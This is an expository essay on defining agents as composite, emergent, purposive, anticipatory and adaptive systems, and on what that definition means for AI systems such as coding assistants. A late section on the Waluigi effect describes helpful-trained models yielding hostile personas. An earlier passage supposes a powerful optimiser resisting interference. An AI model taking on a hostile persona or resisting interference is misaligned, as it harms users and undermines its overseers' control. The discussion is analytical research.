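# Agents as composite, emergent, purposive, anticipatory and adaptive systems, and what this definition means for AI

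## The word agent and the five-part definition

In computer science, biology and philosophy, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People and animals are the standard examples. Many writers add firms, ant colonies and single cells, and software developers now use the word for AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps. People have long disagreed about what else a system must do to count as an agent. Some definitions require so little that a thermostat qualifies. A much more demanding definition requires an agent to be composite (it relies on other agents), emergent (it can do things that its parts cannot), purposive (it pursues goals), anticipatory (it acts on internal predictions) and adaptive (it changes itself).

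The choice of definition matters most where a system's boundaries are unclear. An AI program may consist of several models, ordinary software and a person who gives instructions. Anyone who wants to test it for dangerous goals, or to say who is responsible for what it did, first has to decide which of these is the agent.

### Broad definitions and the thermostat

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the best-known definition in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They called an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, such as motors or a screen. What this definition covers depends almost entirely on what counts as an environment. In their 1990s paper *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's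 input and receives its output, every program is an agent. Their test case was a payroll program, which works out salaries once a month and should not count as an agent under any definition.

Also in 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties of an agent. It is autonomous, meaning that it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it exchanges messages with other agents in some language. It is reactive, so it perceives changes around it and responds in time. It is also pro-active, so it takes the initiative toward goals. The list is still cited, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reprints it in full beside definitions from present-day software companies. But Franklin and Graesser were not sure that it excludes the payroll program if someone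 gives the program a graphical interface and a crude language for messages.

Franklin and Graesser define an agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't meet this definition, because this month's payslips do not normally change next month's input and the program lies idle between runs. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects as the user types might pass. Franklin and Graesser meant very little by "its own agenda". They imagined an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells him, and they counted even him as acting on his own agenda, though only just.

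A thermostat easily meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. As Wooldridge describes it in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, its sensor gives one of two signals, too cold or OK, and two rules connect these signals to its two actions, heating on and heating off. These rules are its policy, which means the way a system chooses actions from what it has observed, and they are about as simple as a policy can be. The thermostat senses the room, acts on it for years and changes the temperature it will sense next, and its agenda is the setting on the dial. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats and bacteria are agents, but they thought their class of agents too large to be useful without further requirements. Wooldridge granted that one can view any control system as an agent, but he kept the phrase "intelligent agent" for systems that also respond flexibly, take the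 initiative and interact with others.

With a class this broad, calling something an "agent" conveys hardly any information about it. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a thermostat keeps the heating on but never shuts the window, and knowing that it is an "agent" gives no reason to expect that it would.

Since 2025 several computer scientists have tried to narrow the word again. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires lasting, measurable effects on an environment, goals that adjust to it, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. A month after that paper appeared, the software developer Willison (2025) thought that "agent" might finally have a widely enough accepted definition to be useful jargon. Theorists are further from agreement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*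 (2026) lists five elements, including a standing intent and an appraisal of what is significant, and excludes thermostats, scripts and bare language models. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties: persistence, autonomy, goals that are often vague or in conflict, and an open environment. It acknowledges that each of these existed in earlier systems and that only their combination in one general-purpose system is new.

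### The five conditions

The five-part definition goes further than any of these. A system is an agent only if it meets all of the following:

- Composite: it consists of other agents, or other agents built it, or it depends on other agents in order to operate.
- Emergent: the whole can do something that no part can do alone and that is not a mere sum of the parts' contributions.
- Purposive: it has a goal, and its behaviour changes with circumstances in ways that keep the goal within reach.
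- Anticipatory: it chooses what to do now by means of an internal model of what will happen later.
- Adaptive: it can change its own rules of behaviour, and not merely its outputs, in response to experience.

The composite condition excludes a mechanism that stands alone. What else it excludes depends on which of the three readings one takes. A thermostat fails on one reading because it contains no agents, but passes on another because people built it. The idea belongs mainly to biosemiotics, the study of signs and their interpretation in living things. Sharov (2021) holds that every agent except the primordial systems at the origin of life has one or more parent agents. Cells also produce subagents (parts that are themselves agents to some degree) to run metabolism, copy nucleic acids and build proteins. A similar idea developed separately in robotics. Rodney Brooks's mobile robot Herbert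 has a layered control system, and Franklin and Graesser counted every layer as an agent because each one senses and acts to perform its own task.

This requirement is unusual, though. Definitions in computing that mention other agents mostly require the system to interact with them. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, names four pillars of artificial agency: intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and sociality. The last is essentially the observation that most agents operate among other agents, people and tools, which an agent can do without containing other agents.

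The emergent condition excludes collections whose behaviour is only the sum of what their parts do, such as ten people who move ten boxes by carrying one each. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating mere accumulations from emergent behaviours, which no part shows individually. The idea comes from complexity science, and the usual reference is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". In *Hierarchical Agency*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit endorses a contrast between an ant colony or a corporation and a random crowd. An observer often predicts the colony or corporation better by treating the whole as an agent with goals, but predicts the crowd better from the people in it and the physics of crowding.

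The definition requires purpose as well as emergence because emergence alone would admit a toolbox. A hammer and a chisel together can do what neither can do alone, but the toolbox is only an aggregate of capabilities, a set of abilities that someone can use together but that no goal of the whole organises. The purposive condition also excludes things that merely end up somewhere. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a grain of sand in a current with the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. The two may trace similar paths, but only the larva's path depends on where it needs to end up. Ordinary computer procedures are a harder case, because each has a goal in the thin sense that its programmer intended a result. Wooldridge's answer is that such a procedure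 assumes the world won't change while it runs. If its assumptions become false halfway through, it carries on regardless or crashes. The purposive condition draws on the philosophy of biology and on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control.

The thermostat most clearly fails the last two conditions, anticipation and adaptation. It has no model of the room an hour from now, and although its output changes with the temperature, its two rules stay fixed. But these conditions also exclude systems that others might count as agents. Franklin and Graesser deliberately included agents that react without consulting any model. Wooldridge observed that learning is undesirable in some applications. An engineer might want an aircraft's control system to have fixed rules, for example, and under the five-part definition that system is not an agent.

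Anticipation and adaptation owe most to John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection). Holland also comes nearest to the whole definition, though no single author is known to have proposed all five conditions together, and it is best taken as a combination of several traditions. *Complex Adaptive Systems*, an online summary by Psych Safety, reports that Holland ascribed three properties to economies, ecologies, immune systems and brains in a 1992 essay: their parts evolve or learn, their aggregate behaviour emerges from interactions and is not simply a sum, and they anticipate. They anticipate because their parts carry internal models, so an expected oil shortage can raise prices even if it never comes. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in a survey of his work, add that such systems adapt by continually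 adjusting behavioural rules through evolution and learning.

Holland's agents, however, are the parts that make up a complex adaptive system. His three properties do not include a goal for the whole system, and an economy can have all three without having a goal. The five-part definition in effect turns his description of a population of agents into a test for a single agent, and adds purpose and reliance on other agents.

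### A fact about the system or about the observer

Read strictly, the definition makes a system an agent if and only if it meets all five conditions. Mathematics has many definitions like this, but Franklin and Graesser doubted that concepts about the real world can be defined so sharply, and they offered their own definition knowing it would fail at the margins. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* relaxes its minimum requirements by allowing each element to be present only in part. Others drop the cut-off and treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton, for example, give each system a profile along seven dimensions. Biology also has rival lists, such as the three requirements of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009).

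It may also be a mistake to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing. Russell and Norvig chose the words "can be viewed as" deliberately, because they meant their notion of an agent as a tool for analysis and did not think it divided the world into agents and non-agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea most fully. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a long post on an online forum for alignment research, explains his three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one predicts a housekeeping robot's movements using its material parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes the robot will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the robot as a rational agent, ascribes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

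An observer follows rules in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system. The observer starts with the beliefs the system ought to have, which are roughly the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If a group in a pub is arguing about AI while a football match plays on the television, the people who care about football will come away with beliefs about the score. The observer also ascribes obvious desires, such as those for survival, food and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes will help it satisfy them. The observer assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as far as the system's mistakes require.

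Dennett's position lies between realism and interpretationism. Realists hold that beliefs are in the head, where a good enough science could find them. Interpretationists hold that whether someone has a belief is a matter of interpretation, like whether someone has style. In Dennett's view, the patterns that the intentional stance picks out are objective, and so is its success or failure at prediction, but nobody can see the patterns without adopting the stance. Whether observers need the stance depends on their abilities, since Martians who could compute every human movement from physics would not need to treat people as agents.

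Scientists of different training already disagree in much this way. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a brain that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops. The density of protoplasm $\rho_i$ in each segment of its tubes drifts toward a setpoint $\rho_i^*$, which depends on nutrients, and toward the densities of the neighbouring segments $N(i)$:

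$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the feedback and $\beta$ is the rate of diffusion between segments. The control theorist calls this minimal agency. A cognitive scientist notes that nothing in the equation represents a memory or a plan, and denies that the mould is an agent. A developmental biologist sees competent regions that coordinate toward a goal, and a computer scientist sees a parallel search algorithm. Hallgren concludes that ascribing agency means choosing a compressed model that predicts well for some purpose. But the equation is linear, so with fixed setpoints the densities settle into a smoothed copy of those setpoints, and the short route wins only if the modeller chose setpoints that favour it.

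Other researchers look for agents in the system itself. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from the idea that the laws of physics are the same inside a person and in an empty room, so something other than the laws must make one region an agent. He works with toy universes whose variables update step by step under fixed probabilities. He first defines an entity, which is a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To measure this, he takes each way of dividing the pattern into pieces, compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the pieces were independent, and keeps the lowest score. Soap bubbles also qualify as entities, so being an entity is not enough to be an agent, and he goes on to define action and perception. He does not define the pursuit of goals, which the intentional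 stance supplies easily.

The stance has its own gap, because past success in predicting a system from its beliefs and desires doesn't explain why those predictions should keep working. Commenting on jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the stance explains the human concept of agency but denied that it can support arguments about AI risk, which concern what a system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. jbkjr replied that one can require a model that also holds in new situations, but conceded that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a related objection, that if outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, then agency is in effect defined by behaviour, and a good mimic is an agent. A commenter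 on the forum post gave the example of a metal ball that seems to go where it wants because somebody is moving a magnet.

The five conditions fall on different sides of this dispute. Anticipation and adaptation depend on mechanism, specifically on whether a system consults an internal model and whether it rewrites its own rules. Two programs could behave identically for a year and differ on both counts. Purpose is much closer to what the stance captures. A person can therefore use the stance to find candidates for the five-part definition, but must also examine how they work, because predicting a system's behavior well doesn't show that it is anticipatory or adaptive.

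### A coding assistant

An AI coding assistant is a useful example throughout, because people call more than one of its parts "the agent". It has five parts: a language model, a scaffold, some tools, a memory file and a human who sets tasks.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. Repeatedly choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and running the network again produces a paragraph or a piece of program code. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. If the human asks for a repair to a function that gets leap years wrong, the scaffold puts together a text with the request, the contents of the memory file and a list of tools, which might search files, edit them and run tests. The model outputs text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The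 scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of a tool request. The model may also have the scaffold write a line to the memory file, such as that the project stores dates in an odd format, and the scaffold will include that line in the text at the start of the next session.

Franklin and Graesser's two objections to the payroll program also apply to a single call to the language model, which runs once and stops, and whose output does not by itself change what it will receive next. The loop removes both objections because the assistant works over time and each edit changes the files it will read next. The memory file meets the requirement in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that awareness of state persist between interactions.

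Some assistants also start subagents, which are further runs of a model with their own instructions. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #1*, describes a case where Claude Cowork, a consumer product from the AI company Anthropic, gave up on a subagent and did the work itself. Chai and Railton observe that, for the most part, people still set the goals for such systems, and the systems are free to choose sub-goals and plans. That is more freedom than George allowed.

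## Composite agents and their dependence on other agents

The coding assistant relies on other agents in at least three ways. People at an AI company trained its model and wrote its scaffold. While it works, it may start subagents and give each one part of the job. It also does nothing until a human sets a task. A system can rely on other agents in any one of these ways without the other two, and each way corresponds to one reading of the composite condition.

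### Made of agents, built by agents, dependent on agents

Biologists who call an organism composite usually mean that it is made of agents. Michael Levin describes living things as layered, from networks of molecules up to whole colonies, with every layer made of agents that solve problems. For example, an animal finds food, and a cell finds a workable pattern of gene activity.

In *Towards a Biosemiotic Theory of Evolution*, Alexei Sharov (2021) counts organs, tissues, cells, the compartments inside cells and even some working molecules as agents. One such molecule is the ribosome, which reads the genetic code three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing protein. No physical law links three letters to one amino acid, so in his view the ribosome interprets a sign. Most biologists don't think such components are alive. In *Semiotics of Potential Meanings*, Sharov (2023)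 gives this as a reason to base the theory on agents rather than organisms, and he points out that physiologists already experiment on subagents. An insect's response to a smell depends on its sex, memory and condition, so they attach electrodes to a single antenna and measure its response instead. The antenna does respond without the rest of the insect, but responding to a smell falls some way short of having a goal.

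Nobody disputes that a firm's employees are agents, but there is doubt about whether the firm itself is one. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, writes that philosophers still disagree about the question in his title.

The idea that other agents must have built the system comes from Sharov's rule that agents have parents. A new cell in an animal's body, for example, always comes from the division of a cell of the same kind. The rule also holds for machines. Sharov classes thermostats, cars and robots as human-dependent agents and compares them to the parts of a cell, because people make them to support human functions much as a cell makes ribosomes.

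This reading excludes very little. It excludes a tornado, which organises itself without parents, but not a flame, since one flame can light another. Sharov has to exclude flames on other grounds, because they don't regulate the flow of energy that sustains them or pass on a way of doing so. The reading also makes agency depend on a system's history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning turning a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. The copy would walk home and write philosophy papers, but it has no parents, so on this reading it isn't an agent. Anyone who wants the word "agent" to help predict behaviour should find that hard to accept.

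Dependence in operation has had less attention. The nearest thing to a theory of it is a forum post, *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*. A scaffolded reproducer can reproduce only by using machinery that isn't its own. ("Scaffolded" here doesn't refer to the software around a language model.) Genes and viruses are the standard cases, and mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, are a less clear one. The post then examines how well the idea applies to agency. The coding assistant looks like a good candidate for a scaffolded agent, because it needs someone else to supply a task and cannot run without the company's servers.

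But dependence needs a limit, because almost everything eventually depends on other agents. A thermostat needs electricity, and people run the power station. One could ask whether the system would still pursue its goal if the other agents vanished for as long as the goal normally takes. By that test, a thermostat with a charged battery is independent for months, and a coding assistant is independent for the length of one task if the servers stay up and it needs no approvals. Only dependence on agents counts. The assistant can't do without the program that runs its tests, but that program isn't an agent, just as the oxygen a person breathes isn't one.

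### How agents combine

Sharov and Morten Tønnessen give the fullest biological account of composite agency. They hold that agents typically have multiple subagents, and that a higher-level agent needs them to build itself reliably, survive disturbances and adapt. This claim is weaker than the composite condition because it implies that an agent without subagents would be fragile and slow to adapt, but would still be an agent.

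In this account, subagents are semi-autonomous, and their relations are partly cooperative and partly antagonistic, in a balance that shifts over time. Subagents try out variations in structure and function, some of which help the whole organism survive a severe change in its environment. One subagent can also create conditions that help, block or redirect another's evolution or learning, much as a manager decides which skills a trainee can practise.

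Composite agents form in two ways. In one, identical agents reproduce without separating and then specialise. A fertilised egg divides, the daughter cells stay together, and some become muscle while others become nerve. In the other, unlike agents join in a symbiotic community and then adapt to each other. Lichens formed this way from fungi and algae, and mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Conflict is less likely in the first case because cells in one body carry nearly the same genes, so the body's eggs or sperm pass on a muscle cell's genes even if that cell never reproduces. A fungus and an alga have separate descendants, so either can gain in ways that harm the other. AI systems show both patterns. Some assistants start copies of one model with different instructions, and others combine models from different companies.

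An organism can also acquire genes or symbionts from another organism, and a subagent can break free, infect other agents or kill its host. One cancer of dogs began in a single animal thousands of years ago, and its cells have spread from dog to dog ever since. Sharov and Tønnessen conclude that the long-term fate of any composite agent is fundamentally uncertain, and that this gives its parts a mixed identity. The dog's cell was a subagent for most of its history, then became something closer to a parasite without much change in its machinery.

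### The regress

The composite condition defines agents by their relation to other agents, which must presumably be agents in the same sense. If this is taken literally to mean that every agent must contain smaller agents, nothing can meet the condition. Those smaller agents must contain agents too, and so on down, but somewhere at or below the level of molecules nothing pursues a goal. The smallest candidates therefore contain no agents and fail the condition. The candidates one level up are then made of things that aren't agents, so they fail too, and the same reasoning rules out cells, organs and people.

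If every agent needs other agents to build it, the same problem extends back in time, so Sharov needs his exception for the origin of life. Dependence in operation can avoid the problem if it is mutual, as it is between the fungus and the alga in a lichen. If both are agents, each depends on an agent and the condition holds. But the condition is also consistent with neither being an agent, so it doesn't determine which description is right.

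One way out is to let the chain end in something that isn't an agent. In *ricraz's shortform*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who posts on the same forum as "ricraz", proposes subagents that consist of heuristics (rules of thumb), lower-level subagents or both, and that become more goal-directed at higher levels. He credits the idea to earlier writers such as Marvin Minsky, whose 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind made of mindless parts. Ngo's proposal describes the structure well, but the lowest subagents consist only of heuristics, so they still fail a strict composite condition and, as before, so do the agents built from them.

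Using "agent" in two senses solves this problem. The whole must meet all five conditions, but its parts need only be agents in the ordinary sense, systems that act in pursuit of goals, however simply. A bacterium then counts as composite if its ribosomes pursue goals, even if the ribosomes contain no agents themselves. A box containing two thermostats also counts as composite, but the other conditions exclude it.

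Requiring an agent to depend on other agents, rather than be composed of them, also stops the downward regress, since an agent that depends on others can be simple inside. But this requirement is circular in the lichen case, and it is so loose that it needs the time limit suggested above. It also still excludes the first living things, which had no other agents to depend on.

The remaining option is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) argues that agency comes from the right kind of hierarchical structure inside a system and that it is graded. (A hierarchy of controls need not be a hierarchy of agents, so this view doesn't entail the composite condition.) On a graded view, an organ has less agency than the animal, a cell may have less than the organ, and a ribosome has hardly any. But if agency reaches zero at some level, there is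 still a base of non-agents. If it never quite does, even a pebble has parts with a trace of agency, and the composite condition excludes nothing. A graded view therefore still needs a boundary between agents and non-agents, though a less abrupt one. Using two senses of "agent" seems the simplest fix, and the rest of this section assumes it.

### A simple, solitary optimiser

Even after the repair, the condition excludes some systems that look very much like agents. Around 2010, computer scientists built a small program called MC-AIXI-CTW. It approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The program learned noughts and crosses and a cut-down version of Pac-Man by playing them, without being told the rules. One of its modules predicts what will follow each action and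 another searches through possible sequences of actions, but neither pursues anything without the other.

The program has a goal, acts on internal predictions and learns, but it contains no agents. If "composite" means "built by other agents", the program meets that requirement, but so does a thermostat. If it means "made of agents", the program isn't an agent, which seems wrong. A much more powerful program of the same design could pursue a goal across many situations and resist interference, and it would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it an agent.

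Defenders of composite agency reasonably reply that designs like this don't scale. AIXI itself is uncomputable, and an agent with limited time and memory may do better as a coalition of specialised parts. Some grant that the two designs would behave alike with unlimited computation, but expect the coalition to be the better model until machines can plan in the real world as precisely as chess programs plan in chess. They may well be right, but this is an empirical claim about which designs succeed. It doesn't belong in a definition, because it would then be true of every agent automatically and no discovery could refute it.

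### One kind of object at every level

If many agents consist of other agents, a theory of them should describe whole and part in the same terms. Jan Kulveit argues that no such mathematics exists, and in *Hierarchical Agency* he sets three requirements for it. Objects at different levels must be of the same type, the theory must be expressive enough for real situations, and the objects must represent intentions in some way. He gives the example of a formalism in which agents vote and the result is a contract. This fails the first requirement because a contract isn't an agent, so the theory can't treat it as a member of something larger.

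Kulveit considers a theory expressive enough if it can describe conflict between levels, or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal, which is a goal that one level has about another. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which represent an agent by the options open to it and to its environment, come close, but Kulveit finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs and goals. He would like a theory precise enough to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the current state of the subject to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when people knew a great deal about war and board games but few suspected that one branch of mathematics could cover both.

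Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience which says that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. If a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is then a prediction that is easier to fulfil by acting than to revise, so beliefs and goals are the same type of object. In principle, this type of object can exist at every level of a composite agent.

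A group of active-inference agents isn't automatically a larger active-inference agent. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that minimise its expected free energy, which is high when the agent expects outcomes it doesn't prefer or expects to stay uncertain. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated such agents playing games with several stable outcomes, and the group as a whole did not necessarily minimise this quantity. A theory therefore needs a criterion for when a group becomes a larger agent of the same kind.

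Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that holds whether it is applied to a country, a company, a person or a part of a person. He objects that active inference gives one level a special status, because its agents cooperate perfectly inside themselves and behave strategically only toward others. He proposes modeling every agent as a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate.

The standard alternative is to add up the members' utilities, which measure how much each member values an outcome. John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible assumptions, if a group of utility maximisers itself maximises utility, it must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Whoever's utility has more weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so a crumb of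 extra cake could decide the outcome.

Critics replied that the example is less bad than it looks. People who value cake in strict proportion to its size would accept an all-or-nothing deal that gave them more on average, and maximising the weighted sum would give people with diminishing returns a sensible split. They added that a merger that doesn't maximise such a sum generally gives both people less than they could have had. Ngo largely accepted this for ideal bargainers, but he replied that real ones can't see each other's utilities, have reasons to lie about them, and won't hand over control on a promise. They need a procedure that gives them a reason to be honest, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing.

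Ngo suggests that a mind could use a prediction market among its subagents to settle what is true, an auction to assign the right to carry out a plan, and a vote to decide what to value. These procedures alone don't meet Kulveit's first requirement because a decision procedure, like a contract, has no beliefs or goals. Ngo therefore treats the market's prices as the beliefs of the whole and the result of the vote as its goals. He hypothesises, without proof, that this design and bargaining among utility maximisers would often lead to the same result.

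The proposal also makes strong assumptions about the parts. Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents optimise for their own interests and have some awareness of their situation, including a sense of self-preservation. He finds this plausible for a subagent that corresponds to a broad worldview but less and less plausible for lower-level subagents, which is awkward for a theory meant to hold at every scale. A commenter on the later proposal also doubted that scale alone could be enough, because cooperation depends on what competition selects for. Ants cooperate within a colony mostly because they survive or die together, and a theory that ignores this would not predict where one agent ends and the next begins.

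### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, arrived at the idea of subagents in 2019 by studying preferences. Theorists often argue that an agent that nobody can exploit must act as though it maximised a single utility function. Wentworth dropped the argument's assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

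A couple may move house only if both agree, even though one prefers the city and the other the coast. Both like a flat with a balcony better than one without, but they won't swap either city flat for a seaside cottage, or the cottage for either flat. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to value the cottage the same as each flat, and so value the two flats equally. Still, nobody can exploit the couple. A swindler couldn't move them from the better flat to the cottage and then to the worse flat, because the partner who prefers the city would veto the first move.

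In symbols, the household prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when every member does:

$$a \succ b \iff u_i(a) > u_i(b) \text{ for all } i$$

Wentworth pointed out that this also works in reverse. If a system has consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite set of options, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes would behave the same way. He used the result to argue that committees are often a better model of real systems than single maximisers. For instance, what a financial market as a whole will trade depends on who holds what, and therefore on its past.

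In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such committees have a reason to dissolve themselves. Suppose that one of two offers will arrive tomorrow with equal probability. One gives the first member 2 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the opposite. Because each member has a veto, the committee would refuse either offer and gain nothing. If the members agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.5$. A committee that makes every such agreement behaves like a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo's worry about trust applies here too, because one member will always want to back out after the offer arrives.

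Wentworth's result makes the composite condition too easy to satisfy. The couple really are two agents, but one person who can't decide between the city and the coast may have the same preferences, and so can also be modelled as a committee.

### Pooling probabilities

The most developed attempt to meet Kulveit's first requirement is Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, an agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability, so they define the utility of an outcome $o$ for agent $i$ as the logarithm of its probability:

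$$U_i(o) = \log P_i(o)$$

Combining agents then means combining distributions. Let the weights $\beta_i$ add up to one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, with each raised to the power of its weight, and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to one:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

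Logarithmic pooling is the same as adding up the members' utilities and turning the sum back into probabilities. It also suits language models, which end by scoring each possible next fragment of text. These scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so if parts of a network each add to the scores, their contributions multiply when the scores are turned into probabilities.

Suppose an AI can give a blunt, a tactful or a flattering reply. One subagent gives these probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two have equal weight. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each reply, which is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.245$ for the blunt one, $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.3$ for the tactful one and 0.245 for the flattering one. Dividing by their sum, 0.79, gives about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Linear pooling gives 0.35, 0.30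 and 0.35. Only logarithmic pooling makes the compromise the most likely reply, because a product falls steeply when any one subagent gives an outcome a low probability. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and using its probabilities, and neither subagent gives the tactful reply the highest probability.

Lee and colleagues then ask whether the members gain by joining. A member's gain is its expected utility when the whole chooses, minus its expected utility when it chooses alone:

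$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

In the example both members lose, so a compromise doesn't have to be a mutual gain. But take two subagents that already agree on tact and differ only over the second choice:

| Members' probabilities | Logarithmic pool | Each member's gain | Linear pool | Each member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) | −0.43 | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | −0.45 |
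| (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) | (0.03, 0.94, 0.03) | +0.04 | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | −0.09 |

In the second row each subagent holds back the other's odd preference, and the whole is tactful more often than either would be alone.

The paper proves that this can happen for any number of members as long as there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, it can't happen for two members who disagree. The pooled probability of the first outcome lies between theirs, so pooling raises the lower probability and lowers the higher one. The member with the lower probability gains only if its probability was already above one half, and the member with the higher probability gains only if its probability was below one half. Both can't be true, because the lower probability would then be greater than the higher one.

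Under linear pooling, no member can gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are. When each member decides alone, the members who give an outcome a higher probability also give it a higher utility. Averaging their probabilities breaks this match, so the weighted average of their gains can never be positive. Logarithmic pooling is also limited, because some sets of agents can't all gain, whatever their weights.

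The framework treats a composite agent and its members in the same way. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the larger pool's distribution unchanged. But a member can gain from joining a larger agent while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a person who wants both to sleep and to do well at work may gain by joining a firm, at the expense of the part that wants to sleep.

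How much does this say about real language models? One difficulty is that any distribution splits into any number of distinct subagents. To split one in two, choose almost any first subagent and solve for the second:

$$P_2(o) \propto \left(\frac{P(o)}{P_1(o)^{\beta_1}}\right)^{1/\beta_2}$$

The result is always a valid distribution, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence that a network contains those subagents. Showing that a model contains them would require evidence from its internal workings. The theory also covers only a single time step, the choice of one fragment of text, whereas most goals take many steps to reach.

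Equating probability with utility is also questionable. A language model may give a rude word a high probability because it is completing a rude character's sentence, and such a prediction need not be a preference. Moreover, an agent's own distribution is not the one that maximizes its utility. The subagent that gives the blunt reply a probability of 0.6 would score higher if the whole were blunt every time. Part of what the paper counts as gain therefore arises because the whole puts more probability than its members do on something they all like.

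Lee and colleagues nevertheless apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, named on alignment forums after a video game villain. After training a model to be helpful, people have sometimes found it easier to get the opposite character out of it. The paper treats the helpful persona, Luigi, and the hostile one as subagents. It proves that if Luigi gains weight, no persona on Luigi's side loses any, and the whole model's behaviour stays almost unchanged, then some opposed persona must also gain weight. It also proves that, for the same small total change to the model, drawing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

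The first of these results depends heavily on its conditions. If the total must stay fixed and nothing on Luigi's side may shrink, only the other side can absorb the change. The paper makes this assumption because developers usually penalise large departures from the original model during training, but developers also train models to change their behaviour. Once they allow enough change, the theorem no longer guarantees an increase in the opposed persona. It describes one way the effect could arise, and experiments are needed to show whether it arises that way in a given model.

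### Parts that are not agents

A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* suggested that the key question may simply be whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned. Kulveit replied that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in much the way a human mind is, and that the top level need not be the powerful one. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is a higher-level agent than its members but a very weak one. He also finds that this picture matches experience. Some people run what he calls an internal dictatorship and suppress many of their own motives, while he tries to have his different desires trust the whole.

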